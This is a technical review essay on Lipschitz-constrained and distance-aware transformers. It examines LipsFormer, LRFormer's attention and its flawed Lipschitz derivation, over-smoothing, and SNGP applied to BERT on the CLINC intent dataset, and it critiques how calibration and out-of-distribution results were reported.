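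LipsFormer also reduces the weight of its residual branches. If a branch has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the block x + f(x) can double a distance, and 24 such blocks can multiply it by 17 million. A weighted average, (1 − w)x + w·f(x), never increases distances. With w = 1/24, each block also preserves at least 0.92 of any distance, and 24 blocks preserve at least 0.12. Reducing the weight of the branches can therefore also provide a useful lower bound, provided that each branch really has a constant of at most 1. As with tight spectral bounds, this makes the blocks less flexible.

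In 2025, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues developed ways to limit the norms of a transformer's weight matrices throughout training and combined them with reweighted residual branches. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, describe the aim of that work as an explicit Lipschitz bound with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Enforcing a maximum norm is stricter than adding a penalty to the loss, which only discourages large weights, but it limits only how much a matrix can stretch distances and doesn't stop it from shrinking them.

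Furuya and colleagues construct a transformer from layers that never stretch distances. Their feed-forward layer is

x − τ Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²

and their attention layer moves a token x according to the other tokens y_j, its *context*:

x − η Σ_j p_j A y_j, with p_j proportional to exp(x · A y_j)

Both layers take a gradient descent step on a convex function, which doesn't move points farther apart if the step is short enough. In the attention layer, the derivative is I − ηC, where I is the identity matrix, η is the step size and C is the covariance matrix of the vectors A y_j. The same kind of variance makes ordinary attention unstable, but this layer subtracts it. If η is at most 2 divided by the largest value of ‖A y_j‖², every eigenvalue of I − ηC lies between −1 and 1, so the layer does not stretch distances.

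The layers can still collapse inputs. With W = 1, b = 0 and τ = 1, the feed-forward layer computes x − max(0, x), which maps every positive number to 0. This τ is allowed, since the range here goes up to 2. Setting τ to 0.5 would halve positive numbers and keep them apart, but Furuya and colleagues want stability and robustness, so they have no reason to require it. A smaller η would similarly give the attention layer a lower bound if the context stayed fixed. In self-attention, however, the tokens form the context, so changing the input changes both x and the y_j.

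Furuya and colleagues' main theorem shows that transformers of this kind can approximate every function that returns a single number and satisfies the same Lipschitz limits, to any accuracy, on a bounded set of inputs. It does not show that an accurate classifier exists within those limits or that training would find one. Furuya and colleagues also acknowledge that the permitted η depends on the range of the inputs to each layer, which is hard to determine precisely, and that the proof does not extend to functions with several outputs, such as one logit per class.

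Other methods reduce sensitivity without guaranteeing a particular Lipschitz constant. Yudin and colleagues add a penalty based on their softmax bound to protect image classifiers against *adversarial attacks*. These attacks make small changes to an image to cause a mistake. On CIFAR-100, one version raised accuracy under a standard attack from 13.1% to 18.9% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 91.1% to 88.8%. A milder version kept ordinary accuracy at 91.1% and reached 15.5% under attack.

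In *ART*, Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) propose the *Attention-Regularized Transformer* for text and images. It penalises how strongly each output of the attention layer can react to each input. They argue that a single Lipschitz constant is too crude because sensitivity differs between positions and directions. When classifying film reviews as positive or negative, their method lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy from 92.1% to 91.9%, but raised its accuracy under an attack that replaces words with similar ones from 10.3% to 85.3%.

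Reducing a network's sensitivity to its input can thus leave accuracy nearly unchanged. That result doesn't extend to a lower bound on sensitivity, because penalizing all sensitivity doesn't encourage the network to preserve distances. Bouri and colleagues want the same prediction for two reviews that differ only in their synonyms. A distance-preserving network would have to keep the reviews' features apart, and its output layer would then have to map them to the same prediction.

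### Attention makes tokens more alike

Attention also tends to reduce differences between tokens on its own, because each output is a weighted average. *Mitigating Over-smoothing in Transformers via Regularized Nonlocal Functionals* proves that self-attention layers minimise a quantity that is smaller when tokens are more similar. As a result, the token vectors in deep transformers become nearly identical, an effect called *over-smoothing*.

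Suppose an attention layer replaces each of two token vectors with 0.6 times itself plus 0.4 times the other. This averaging leaves their common part unchanged but multiplies their difference by 0.2, so after five layers only 0.03% of the difference is left. With a skip connection, each layer instead multiplies the difference by 1.2. But it also doubles the common part, so the ratio of the difference to the common part is still multiplied by 0.6 in each layer. After 12 layers, this ratio is 0.2% of its original value. Layer normalisation then rescales the vectors, which removes the growth in their length and leaves them nearly identical. In a real network, the weights vary, and the value matrices and feed-forward layers can counteract the effect, so this example shows only that averaging tends to make tokens more similar.

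Over-smoothing concerns distances between tokens of the same input, while distance awareness concerns distances between different inputs. The two are connected because an input whose tokens have become nearly identical has lost most of the information in the differences between those tokens. With completely even attention and no skip connection, the two-token inputs (1, 3) and (2, 2) both become (2, 2). With a skip connection, they become (3, 5) and (4, 4), which are as far apart as the original inputs.

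Constraining the upper bound may make over-smoothing worse. The softmax bound of Yudin and colleagues is small when attention is nearly even, so penalising it can push the network towards averaging. They also cite earlier work in which feed-forward layers with larger Lipschitz constants helped to keep the tokens from becoming identical. Spectral normalisation of those layers limits this effect. This does not prove that a Lipschitz transformer must over-smooth, but a smaller Lipschitz constant does not necessarily help to preserve distances.

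*Mitigating Over-smoothing in Transformers via Regularized Nonlocal Functionals* counters the loss of differences between tokens by adding a penalty on how far the smoothed tokens move from the layer's input tokens. It derives a new attention layer, NeuTRENO, from the combined objective. NeuTRENO reduced over-smoothing in image classification, image segmentation and language modelling. It pulls each token back towards its earlier value. This is closer to preserving distances than an upper Lipschitz bound is, but it doesn't provide a lower Lipschitz constant either.

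### What is the distance between two texts?

These results all concern distances between vectors, whereas a text is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If length is limited, there are finitely many texts, so every function on them is Lipschitz, and every function that gives different texts different features is bi-Lipschitz for some constants. A lower bound for text therefore means little unless we know how large the constants are and which distance they refer to.

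The usual choice is the distance between *embeddings*, the vectors that the first layer looks up for each token. Bouri and colleagues, for example, let an attacker replace each word with one of its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, up to a maximum distance. This measure is convenient for replacing single words. But words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar contexts, so replacing "good" with "bad" may count as a small change.

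Inserting a word is a problem when comparing texts position by position, because a word added at the beginning shifts all the others and changes the embedding at almost every position. Texts of different lengths also need padding before we can compare them.

Furuya and colleagues treat the context as a probability distribution over token vectors, which lets them compare contexts of any length. They measure the distance between two contexts by how far, on average, the vectors of one would have to move to become those of the other. This distance ignores word order unless the vectors contain information about position, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" can have a distance of zero. Adding positional information separates them, but their distance then depends on how strongly the model encodes position, which has little to do with how much the meaning differs.

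The embeddings are learned, and training may give two tokens nearly the same vector. Swapping one for the other in a text then barely changes the text's embeddings, even if the difference matters for an unfamiliar input. Constraints on the transformer blocks apply only after the embedding lookup, so they can't restore a difference that the embeddings have lost.

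## How does the Lipschitz Regularized Transformer work, and was it calibrated?

The Lipschitz Regularized Transformer (LRFormer) is designed for uncertainty estimation, whereas most of the constrained transformers described so far are designed for stable training or robustness against attacks. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) presents it as an image classifier that beats other single-pass methods at accuracy, calibration and OOD detection. It differs from an ordinary transformer mainly in how it computes attention scores, and it can also use SNGP's Gaussian process (GP) output layer.

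### The attention score

In LRFormer, the score that sets how strongly token i draws on token j is

S_ij = −α ‖q_i − k_j‖² / (‖Q‖_F · R)

As before, q_i is the query of token i and k_j is the key of token j. Q is the matrix of all the queries, and ‖Q‖_F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. R is the length of the longest token vector, and the developer chooses the factor α. The rest of the calculation is the same as in ordinary attention.

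The squared distance comes from the L2 attention of Kim and colleagues. The denominator follows an idea from *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, which introduced a normalisation of attention scores so that deep graph attention networks can train. Ye and colleagues cite a theorem from that paper that gives conditions under which such a division makes attention Lipschitz, but they use a simpler denominator and do not check whether it meets those conditions.

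Rescaling all the tokens together never changes LRFormer's attention weights. For example, if the tokens are the one-dimensional values 0, 10 and −10, and the query and key weights are 1, then ‖Q‖_F is 14.1 and R is 10, so the denominator is 141. The first token's squared distances to the three tokens are 0, 100 and 100, which gives scores of 0, −0.71α and −0.71α. With α = 1, its attention weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The tokens 0, 0.1 and −0.1 give the same weights, because the numerator and the denominator both shrink by a factor of 10,000.

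A larger α concentrates attention on the nearest tokens. Suppose an image has 196 patches whose vectors all have length r, and the query and key matrices preserve lengths. Then ‖Q‖_F is 14r and no squared distance exceeds 4r², so the scores lie between −0.29α and 0. With α = 1, no patch can get more than 1.33 times the weight of another, so attention is close to a plain average. With α = 100, the scores can differ by 29, which is enough for a patch to give almost no weight to most of the others.

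This estimate fits the results that Ye and colleagues report for a small LRFormer on CIFAR-100:

| α | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.4% | 1.706 |
| 100 | 66.0% | 1.371 |
| 500 | 64.0% | 1.404 |
| 1,000 | 62.1% | 1.426 |

They nevertheless used α = 500 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They recommend the highest α that keeps predictive performance, which is odd because they also warn that a large α makes the model less Lipschitz. They could have used the sweep to test their main idea. If the Lipschitz constraint improves calibration, a smaller α should lower the ECE, at least until the model loses too much information. But they report neither ECE nor OOD detection for the different values of α.

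The developer's choice of α also does not limit how sharp attention can become. Doubling both the query and the key matrix multiplies the squared distances by 4 and ‖Q‖_F by 2, so the scores double. The network can therefore offset a small α by learning larger weights. Training used weight decay, which discourages large weights but sets no limit on them.

### Is the attention layer Lipschitz?

In the supplement to their paper, Ye and colleagues derive a bound on how quickly the attention weights can change with the input:

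6α (‖W_Q‖ + ‖W_K‖)² / (‖X‖_F · ‖W_Q‖_F)

where W_Q and W_K are the query and key matrices and X contains all the token vectors. Because ‖X‖_F is in the denominator, the bound grows without limit as the tokens approach zero. A Lipschitz constant has to hold for all inputs, so this is not one.

A small change in the input can cause a much larger change in the attention weights. With α = 1, the first token's weights are (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) for the input (0, t, −t) and (0.48, 0.48, 0.05) for the input (t, t, −t), whatever t is. The two inputs are only t apart, so if t is 0.0001, the weights change by about 3,000 times as much as the input does.

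The derivation also has two errors. It treats ‖Q‖_F as a constant, although the queries depend on the input. Its last step then replaces ‖Q‖_F in the denominator with ‖X‖_F · ‖W_Q‖_F, which is at least as large. This can only make the result smaller, so the result may no longer be an upper bound.

Ye and colleagues then use the bound as if it covered the whole attention layer's output, which also depends on the values. The output can still be Lipschitz, as they conclude, if queries and keys share one matrix. The scores then depend on differences between queries, which shrink along with ‖Q‖_F, so dividing by a small ‖Q‖_F doesn't make the scores blow up. Halving all the tokens makes the weights twice as sensitive, but it also halves the values they average, and the two effects cancel. The output therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant, though not the one in the supplement.

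The claim fails with separate matrices. Suppose each token is a pair of numbers, where the first is its query and the second is both its key and its value. For the tokens (0.001, 1) and (0, −1), with α = 1, the first token puts 98% of its attention weight on itself, and its output is 0.96. Changing its query from 0.001 to −0.001 moves 98% of the weight to the other token, and the output becomes −0.96. This small change has a large effect because the queries are small, so dividing by ‖Q‖_F magnifies the differences between them.

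The conference paper's formulas have separate matrices, but *Uncertainty Estimation in Deterministic Vision Transformer* (Ye, Ma and Cao, 2023), an earlier workshop paper on the same method, uses a single shared matrix. The model's size suggests that the conference experiments did too. A standard 12-layer vision transformer with vectors of 384 numbers has 21.7 million parameters, excluding its output layer. Removing its 12 key matrices leaves 19.9 million, the size given for LRFormer.

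The residual-block theorem requires a Lipschitz constant below 1, which the design does not guarantee even with a shared matrix. Ye and colleagues say that dividing by ‖Q‖_F · R provides "contraction", but nothing in the design limits the value matrix, and doubling that matrix doubles both the output and its Lipschitz constant.

### The other layers and the missing lower bound

The bound for a whole LRFormer layer also includes two layer normalisations and a feed-forward network. For layer normalisation, Ye and colleagues derive a constant of N · max|γ| / √ε, where N is the length of the vector, γ is the learned scale and ε is the small number that prevents division by zero. They do not state N or ε for their models. With N = 384, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, a common setting, the constant is 384,000.

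With two normalisations per layer, the bound rises to 1.5 × 10¹¹ per layer and about 10¹³⁴ over 12 layers, before counting attention or the feed-forward networks. The formula is loose. Measured by Euclidean distance, one normalisation with these settings stretches differences by at most 1,000, but even that allows a factor of 10⁷² over 12 layers. Ye and colleagues bound the feed-forward network by 1.129 (the constant of its activation function) times the spectral norms of its two weight matrices, but do not limit those norms. The whole network may have a finite Lipschitz constant, but one this large places no useful limit on its behaviour.

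LRFormer also lacks a positive lower Lipschitz bound. Ye and colleagues define the bi-Lipschitz condition with a positive lower constant L₁ and attribute LRFormer's OOD detection to a distance-preserving map, but they derive only upper bounds. In their formulas, each layer adds the attention output to its input and then normalises the sum. As with BERT, the lower Lipschitz constant of such a step is zero.

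LRFormer's attention weights stay the same when all the vectors entering a layer double, which removes one way of telling inputs apart. The attention output doubles, and so does its sum with the input. If layer normalisation follows that sum, it removes the factor of 2, and the layer gives almost the same output for an input X and for 2X. With dot-product attention, doubling the tokens would quadruple the scores, so X and 2X would usually get different attention weights and different outputs. In the workshop paper, everything except the attention follows the standard vision transformer, which normalises before each branch, so the skip connection would keep X and 2X distinct.

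The optional GP layer can't restore distances that the hidden layers have lost. It can give OOD inputs a uniform prediction only if the hidden layers have already placed them far from the training features, although Ye and colleagues claim in the supplement that the layer ensures such a prediction.

The direct evidence that LRFormer is distance-aware is a plot of uncertainty on a toy task with two crescent-shaped classes. A small LRFormer's uncertainty follows the shape of the data more closely than that of SNGP, DUE or a deep ensemble. The paper attributes this to the bi-Lipschitz constraint. However, DUE ran without its own constraint on the hidden layers, and the plot doesn't include an ordinary transformer, so the effect of changing the attention is unclear. All the methods classified every test point correctly, so the task is also a weak test of calibration.

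### The headline results

Ye and colleagues report the following test results:

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0% | 0.023 | 0.158 | 79.8% | 0.085 | 0.872 |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 0.018 | 0.138 | 79.9% | 0.025 | 0.847 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 96.6% | 0.010 | 0.114 | 80.2% | 0.021 | 0.666 |
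| LRFormer | 97.2% | 0.012 | 0.100 | 85.2% | 0.018 | 0.538 |

LRFormer's ECE of 0.012 or 0.018 is low, so its confidence was close to its accuracy on familiar test images. Whether it was better calibrated than SNGP is less clear. On CIFAR-100, their ECEs differ by 0.007, while the reported variation is 0.005 for LRFormer and 0.012 for SNGP. On CIFAR-10, the difference is larger than the variation.

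LRFormer is also more accurate than SNGP, which leaves less room for overconfidence. A model that is always 100% confident has an ECE equal to its error rate. On CIFAR-10, the error rate is 0.028 for LRFormer and 0.041 for SNGP, and their ECEs are 43% and 44% of these values. On CIFAR-100, each model's ECE is 12% of its error rate. This comparison is crude, since ECE need not be proportional to the error rate, but it suggests that LRFormer's lower ECE may simply reflect its higher accuracy.

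For OOD detection, the main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which also depends only on the ranking of the inputs and equals 1 when the separation is perfect. With networks trained on CIFAR-10, LRFormer scored slightly higher than SNGP at detecting both house numbers (0.993 against 0.990) and CIFAR-100 images (0.911 against 0.905). With networks trained on CIFAR-100, LRFormer scored clearly higher than SNGP at detecting house numbers (0.955 against 0.923) but lower at detecting CIFAR-10 images (0.777 against 0.801), where the ensemble reached 0.780. This last task is the hardest of the four because both datasets contain small photographs of everyday objects. It is also the task where LRFormer's accuracy advantage of more than five percentage points might have been expected to help.

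All the baseline figures come from other papers. SNGP and DUQ used a wide convolutional network with 36.5 million parameters, so LRFormer's results reflect a different architecture as well as a different kind of attention.

LRFormer probably also had the benefit of pretraining. In the conference paper, Ye and colleagues state that they did not use models pretrained on extra datasets, but they give separate learning rates for pretraining and fine-tuning, and the supplement describes pretraining a 12-layer model on ImageNet. The workshop paper reports the same accuracy, ECE, NLL and AUPR for a model with a GP output layer, initialized with ImageNet weights everywhere except in its attention layers. These are almost certainly the same experiments, although the workshop paper mentions five training runs and the conference paper ten. Roschewitz and colleagues found that pretraining tends to improve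 calibration, so this comparison can't show whether LRFormer's lead comes from the pretraining, the transformer architecture, the GP layer or the new attention.

### Comparing types of attention

A second experiment changes only the attention. Ye and colleagues compare four otherwise identical transformers on CIFAR-100, each at an accuracy of about 85%:

| Attention | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 0.066 | 0.580 |
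| L2 | 0.048 | 0.582 |
| Cosine | 0.028 | 0.626 |
| LRFormer | 0.018 | 0.538 |

This is the best evidence in the paper that the new attention improves calibration, because neither architecture nor accuracy can explain the differences. LRFormer also has the lowest NLL. ECE and NLL rank the other types differently. Cosine attention has less than half the ECE of dot-product attention but the worst NLL of the four, so its probabilities were worse overall even though its confidence was closer to its accuracy.

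The figures are the best test values that each model reached at any time during training, so they are likely to be too low. If a model's test ECE varied between 0.02 and 0.06 from one epoch to the next, the reported figure would be 0.02, but a developer couldn't choose that epoch without looking at the test labels. This procedure also favours models whose ECE fluctuates more, and the figures don't include a measure of variation between training runs. LRFormer's values here, 0.018 and 0.538, are identical to its headline results on CIFAR-100, so Ye and colleagues may have chosen those in the same way.

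Ye and colleagues also do not report a temperature-scaled baseline in any of their experiments. If all of the dot-product model's ECE is overconfidence, its average confidence is about 0.92 at an accuracy of 0.85. A single temperature could close most of that gap and might also improve the other three models. LRFormer's advantage could then shrink or disappear.

### Six-layer transformers trained from scratch

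The fairest comparison with other uncertainty methods uses six-layer transformers without pretraining. The AUROC is for detecting house numbers:

| Model | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 85.9% | 0.697 | 0.755 | 63.0% | 1.786 | 0.783 |
| With DUE | 85.6% | 0.534 | 0.835 | – | – | – |
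| With SNGP | 85.4% | 0.493 | 0.828 | 63.0% | 1.541 | 0.813 |
| LRFormer | 85.3% | 0.445 | 0.850 | 64.0% | 1.404 | 0.842 |

Ye and colleagues write that LRFormer is more accurate than the ordinary transformer on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy is the lowest of the four models. The differences in accuracy are small compared with the reported variation of one to three percentage points. In house-number detection with CIFAR-10 models, LRFormer's lead over DUE and SNGP is also well within the variation of up to 0.05. On CIFAR-100, its lead of 0.029 over SNGP is larger than the reported variation of 0.01. DUE has no CIFAR-100 results because its training did not converge.

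This comparison does not include ECE, but NLL is still informative because the accuracies are so similar. On CIFAR-10, LRFormer's NLL is 36% lower than the ordinary transformer's at almost the same accuracy, so the ordinary transformer was probably much more confident in its mistakes. Temperature scaling, again, tends to reduce this kind of overconfidence.

Much of the improvement may come from the output layer. In a similar comparison in the workshop paper, Ye, Ma and Cao applied only the GP output layers of DUE and SNGP to the transformer and left out spectral normalisation. If they did the same here, and if LRFormer also had a GP output layer, then that layer would account for about four fifths of LRFormer's improvement in NLL on CIFAR-10 and about two thirds on CIFAR-100, and the new attention would account for the rest. Leaving out spectral normalisation here would also mean that LRFormer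 was never compared with a transformer using the complete SNGP method.

In another test, Ye and colleagues gave the six-layer LRFormer pretrained weights from a standard transformer, but only in the feed-forward layers and the layer that encodes patch positions. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 0.850 to 0.913, a gain almost three times LRFormer's lead over the SNGP version. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 64.0% to 66.8% and NLL fell from 1.404 to 1.212, a larger improvement than LRFormer made over SNGP. Even partial pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice between these two methods, which further weakens the headline comparison.

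Ye and colleagues measured LRFormer's calibration only on ordinary test images from the same datasets as the training images. They did not test it on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images, so we don't know whether its confidence falls by the right amount on less familiar inputs. Their OOD tests don't show this either, because they measure only how well the model's confidence ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones.

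### Tests by other researchers

Independent tests of LRFormer are scarce. Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-Ensemble*, include it as a baseline for their own method, an ensemble whose members share one pretrained transformer and differ only in small additions to the attention weights. The task was to classify about 10,000 photographs of pigmented skin lesions from a dataset called HAM10000:

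| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 84.1% | 0.139 | 1.138 | 0.291 |
| L2 attention | 74.1% | 0.065 | 0.766 | 0.360 |
| LRFormer | 74.3% | 0.053 | 0.737 | 0.354 |
| Ensemble of 16 transformers | 85.8% | 0.105 | 0.536 | 0.218 |
| LoRA-Ensemble, 16 members | 88.0% | 0.037 | 0.342 | 0.175 |

LRFormer's ECE was again much lower than the ordinary transformer's, but its accuracy was almost ten percentage points lower. About two thirds of the images in this dataset show ordinary moles, so a model that always answers "mole" would be only about seven points less accurate than LRFormer and could also have an ECE near zero. LRFormer's Brier score was worse than the ordinary transformer's, but its NLL was better because the ordinary transformer made many confident mistakes. The ordinary transformer's ECE of 0.139 is close to its error rate of 0.159,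 so it must have been nearly certain of almost every answer.

The drop in accuracy contradicts the claim that LRFormer improves calibration without sacrificing predictive performance. Pretraining is one likely cause. The ordinary transformer could reuse all its pretrained weights, but LRFormer computes attention from distances, and query and key matrices trained for dot products may be of little use for that. If so, the result is better evidence about replacing attention in an existing model than about training a model with LRFormer's attention from the start.

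The test also gives little evidence that the denominator that distinguishes LRFormer from L2 attention helps. Their ECEs differ by 0.012, but each varied by more than 0.02 between runs, and the other measures are almost the same. In the attention comparison by Ye and colleagues, L2 attention had more than twice LRFormer's ECE. The experiments used different datasets, so their results do not strictly conflict, but LRFormer's advantage did not clearly carry over to the new task.

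Mühlematter and colleagues split the images at random without keeping photographs of the same lesion together, so some test images may closely resemble training images. This would make all the models look better than they are. They also tested OOD detection on CIFAR-100, but did not include LRFormer in that test.

More recent work on uncertainty in transformers has mostly not compared its methods with LRFormer. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration*, treat the blocks of a pretrained transformer as steps of a random process, so that uncertainty can pass from one block to the next. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two text datasets, they compare their method with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and several GP-based methods, but not with LRFormer. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) compares several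 methods on three image and three text datasets, using the same transformer architecture and training procedure for all of them. Its baselines include temperature scaling and SNGP, but not LRFormer. Including LRFormer in either comparison could have shown whether it is better calibrated than an ordinary transformer with temperature scaling.

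## What happened when distance-aware methods were tried on pretrained transformers?

LRFormer changes how a transformer computes attention, so it cannot simply reuse the weights of an existing model. SNGP can reuse pretrained weights because its Gaussian process (GP) output layer fits on top of any network. In 2020, Liu and colleagues tested SNGP on BERT-base, a 12-layer language model that Google had pretrained.

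### Sorting chatbot requests with BERT

The task comes from CLINC, a dataset of short requests to a chatbot. It covers 150 services, with 150 training sentences for each, and also contains 1,500 requests that belong to none of them. Liu and colleagues *fine-tuned* BERT, meaning that they trained it further from its pretrained weights, using only requests that matched a service. They then tested whether the model was less certain about the out-of-scope requests. The 2022 version of the paper has the same figures in a fuller table:

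| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 96.5% | 0.024 | 3.559 | 0.897 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 95.4% | 0.037 | 3.565 | 0.922 |
| GP output layer only | 95.9% | 0.075 | 3.594 | 0.941 |
| SNGP | 96.6% | 0.014 | 1.218 | 0.969 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96.1% | 0.021 | 1.658 | 0.938 |
| Ensemble of ten BERTs | 97.5% | 0.013 | 1.062 | 0.964 |
| Ensemble of SNGP models | 97.4% | 0.009 | 0.918 | 0.973 |

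SNGP clearly improved OOD detection. It put 3.1% of the pairs of in-scope and out-of-scope requests in the wrong order, compared with 10.3% for ordinary BERT. The ensemble of ten ordinary models did about as well as SNGP on detection and ECE, and better on accuracy and NLL, but it took 84 milliseconds per sentence, compared with 17 for SNGP and 10 for ordinary BERT. The version with only spectral normalisation also took 17 milliseconds, although that step shouldn't slow the model at test time, so part of SNGP's extra time probably comes from the implementation.

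### One constrained layer

SNGP is meant to combine a distance-aware output layer with distance-preserving hidden layers. However, Liu and colleagues report in an appendix to the 2020 paper that they applied spectral normalisation, with a bound of 0.95, to only one layer of BERT, the *pooler*. This linear layer processes the classification token's vector after the last transformer block. They left all 12 transformer blocks unconstrained.

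The pooler has no skip connection, so the residual-block theorem does not apply to it, and the bound of 0.95 lets it shrink distances to zero. So neither the pooler nor the blocks below it have a guaranteed lower Lipschitz bound. The good detection results on CLINC are evidence that a particular output layer works on top of BERT, but they do not show that a distance-preserving transformer works.

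Liu and colleagues explain that BERT already preserves distances well because of its pretraining, and that further constraints might harm its predictions and calibration. In *masked language modelling*, the main part of that pretraining, the model fills in words hidden from a text. This rewards it for keeping details of the context that a classifier could ignore. But the model fills in each word from the vector at the hidden position, while the intent classifier reads the classification token. Fine-tuning can also discard details that pretraining preserved, because its loss only rewards the model for telling the 150 services apart. Measuring distances before and after fine-tuning would show how much survives, but the paper doesn't report this.

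Liu and colleagues also switched on layer normalisation between the pooler and the output layer, which gives every vector of 768 features a length of about 27.7 before the learned scale and shift. With SNGP's default length scale, the kernel is almost zero at a distance of 6, which is the distance between two vectors of this length when their directions differ by about 12 degrees. Unless training shrinks the learned scale, the GP layer treats requests as unrelated once their feature vectors differ by more than this angle.

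### How calibrated was BERT with SNGP?

SNGP's ECE of 0.014 is lower than ordinary BERT's 0.024, but it is unclear what these numbers measure. Liu and colleagues computed ECE on in-scope and out-of-scope requests together, and don't explain in their 2020 paper what counts as a correct answer to an out-of-scope request.

If every answer to an out-of-scope request counts as wrong, the reported values are hard to believe. If a quarter of the test requests were out of scope, ordinary BERT would be right on about 72% of all requests, and an ECE of 0.024 would limit its average confidence to at most 75%. If it was calibrated on the in-scope requests, its average confidence on the others could be no more than about 10%. An ordinary softmax classifier is unlikely to have such low confidence on unfamiliar text, especially one that ranks a tenth of the pairs wrongly.

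The NLL is just as puzzling if it covers only in-scope requests. Ordinary BERT gets 3.5% of these wrong. If its correct answers have high confidence and therefore almost no loss, each mistake would need a loss of about 100 to produce an average of 3.559, which means giving the true label a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴. The NLL therefore probably includes out-of-scope requests, for which none of the 150 labels is correct. It may still show that SNGP is less certain about those requests, but it cannot be used to judge the quality of SNGP's probabilities on in-scope requests.

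Spectral normalisation alone raised the AUROC by 0.025 and the GP layer alone by 0.044. Together they raised it by 0.072, close to the sum. The effects on calibration are odd, because each change alone made ECE worse and left NLL almost the same, yet together they lowered ECE by 42% and NLL by 66%. The theory doesn't predict that constraining one layer would affect calibration this much only when a GP layer follows it. The 2020 paper also tested a GP layer with Monte Carlo dropout and no spectral normalisation. That combination had an ECE of 0.015, about the same as SNGP's, so the constraint isn't necessary for a low ECE if one can run ten passes.

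A difference in training may explain some of the improvement. Liu and colleagues found that SNGP worked best with 40 passes through the data and a learning rate of 0.00005, compared with 150 passes and a rate of 0.0001 for the original BERT model. If ordinary BERT used the longer schedule in the comparison, its logits had much more time to grow and make it overconfident. Neither version of the paper compares SNGP with a temperature-scaled BERT, which would show how much of the improvement could come from rescaling the logits by a single number. The 2022 version repeats the 2020 figures, so the two papers provide only one experiment on this question.

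### Distance scores without a new output layer

Mahalanobis scoring is easier to add to a pretrained transformer because it needs only the mean and covariance of the features after fine-tuning. The review *Research and application of Transformer based anomaly detection model* (2024) reports mixed results. One study found that Mahalanobis distance detected unusual text better than softmax confidence or cosine distance, while another found only a weak advantage over cosine distance. A third study tested many combinations of models and distances, and fine-tuned transformers with Mahalanobis distance performed best. The review concludes that the method has some advantage but is not decisively better.

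Vazhentsev and colleagues (2022) combined Mahalanobis scores with spectral normalisation to detect misclassifications by text transformers. A good uncertainty score for this task ranks wrong answers above right ones, even when all the inputs resemble the training data. Distance from the training data does not always produce that ranking. Suppose two equally common classes have a single feature with a standard deviation of 1 and means of −0.5 and 0.5. An input at 0 has a Mahalanobis score of only 0.25, although both classes are equally likely. An input at −2.5 has a score of 4, although the more likely class is correct 92% of the time. The distance score therefore rates the second prediction as more uncertain, even though it is more likely to be correct.

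Distance ranks likely mistakes better when the network has learned features that separate the classes clearly, because ambiguous inputs then tend to fall in the gaps between classes. But Mahalanobis scoring leaves the model's predicted probabilities unchanged, so it doesn't correct them even when it ranks mistakes well.

### Pretraining or output layer?

In Plex, Tran and colleagues (2022) added SNGP-style output layers to large pretrained vision and text models. When such a model outperforms an older network, the improvement may come from pretraining rather than the output layer. Separating the two effects requires comparing ordinary and distance-aware output layers, each with and without pretraining.

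How much a new output layer helps can also depend on pretraining. Suppose it lowers the NLL from 0.70 to 0.50 in a network trained from scratch, but only from 0.30 to 0.28 in a pretrained one. Comparing the original from-scratch network with the pretrained network that has the new layer would show an improvement of 0.42, but someone who starts with a pretrained model would gain only 0.02 from the new layer.

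Every model in the CLINC experiment starts from the same BERT weights, so the AUROC gain of 0.072 must come from the changes after the last block or from the fine-tuning schedule. The experiment didn't include a BERT trained from scratch, so it doesn't measure how much pretraining contributed to ordinary BERT's AUROC of 0.897. In the LRFormer experiments on CIFAR-10, loading only some of the pretrained weights improved OOD detection more than switching from SNGP to LRFormer did.

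### Gaussian processes inside attention

SNGP adds uncertainty only at the output. An alternative is to represent it inside each attention layer. Attention computes a weighted sum of values, and so does a GP's mean prediction, with weights computed from the kernel. Replacing the softmax weights with a kernel matrix therefore makes the attention output a GP's mean, and the GP also provides a variance. At test time, the model samples each layer's output, passes the sample to the next layer, and averages the predictions over several runs.

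Chen and Li introduced a version of this in 2023, called *sparse Gaussian process attention* (SGPA). In the formulas that Dao and colleagues give for it, the mean and covariance of one coordinate of the output, over all the tokens, are

mean = K_qk v, covariance = K_qq + K_qk (K_kk⁻¹ S K_kk⁻¹ − K_kk⁻¹) K_kq

Here K_qk contains the kernel values between queries and keys, v contains the values, and S is a covariance matrix that the model learns. A kernel has to be symmetric, so SGPA uses the same weight matrix for queries and keys. In self-attention, the queries and keys also come from the same tokens, so all the kernel matrices equal K. The covariance then simplifies to K + S − K = S.

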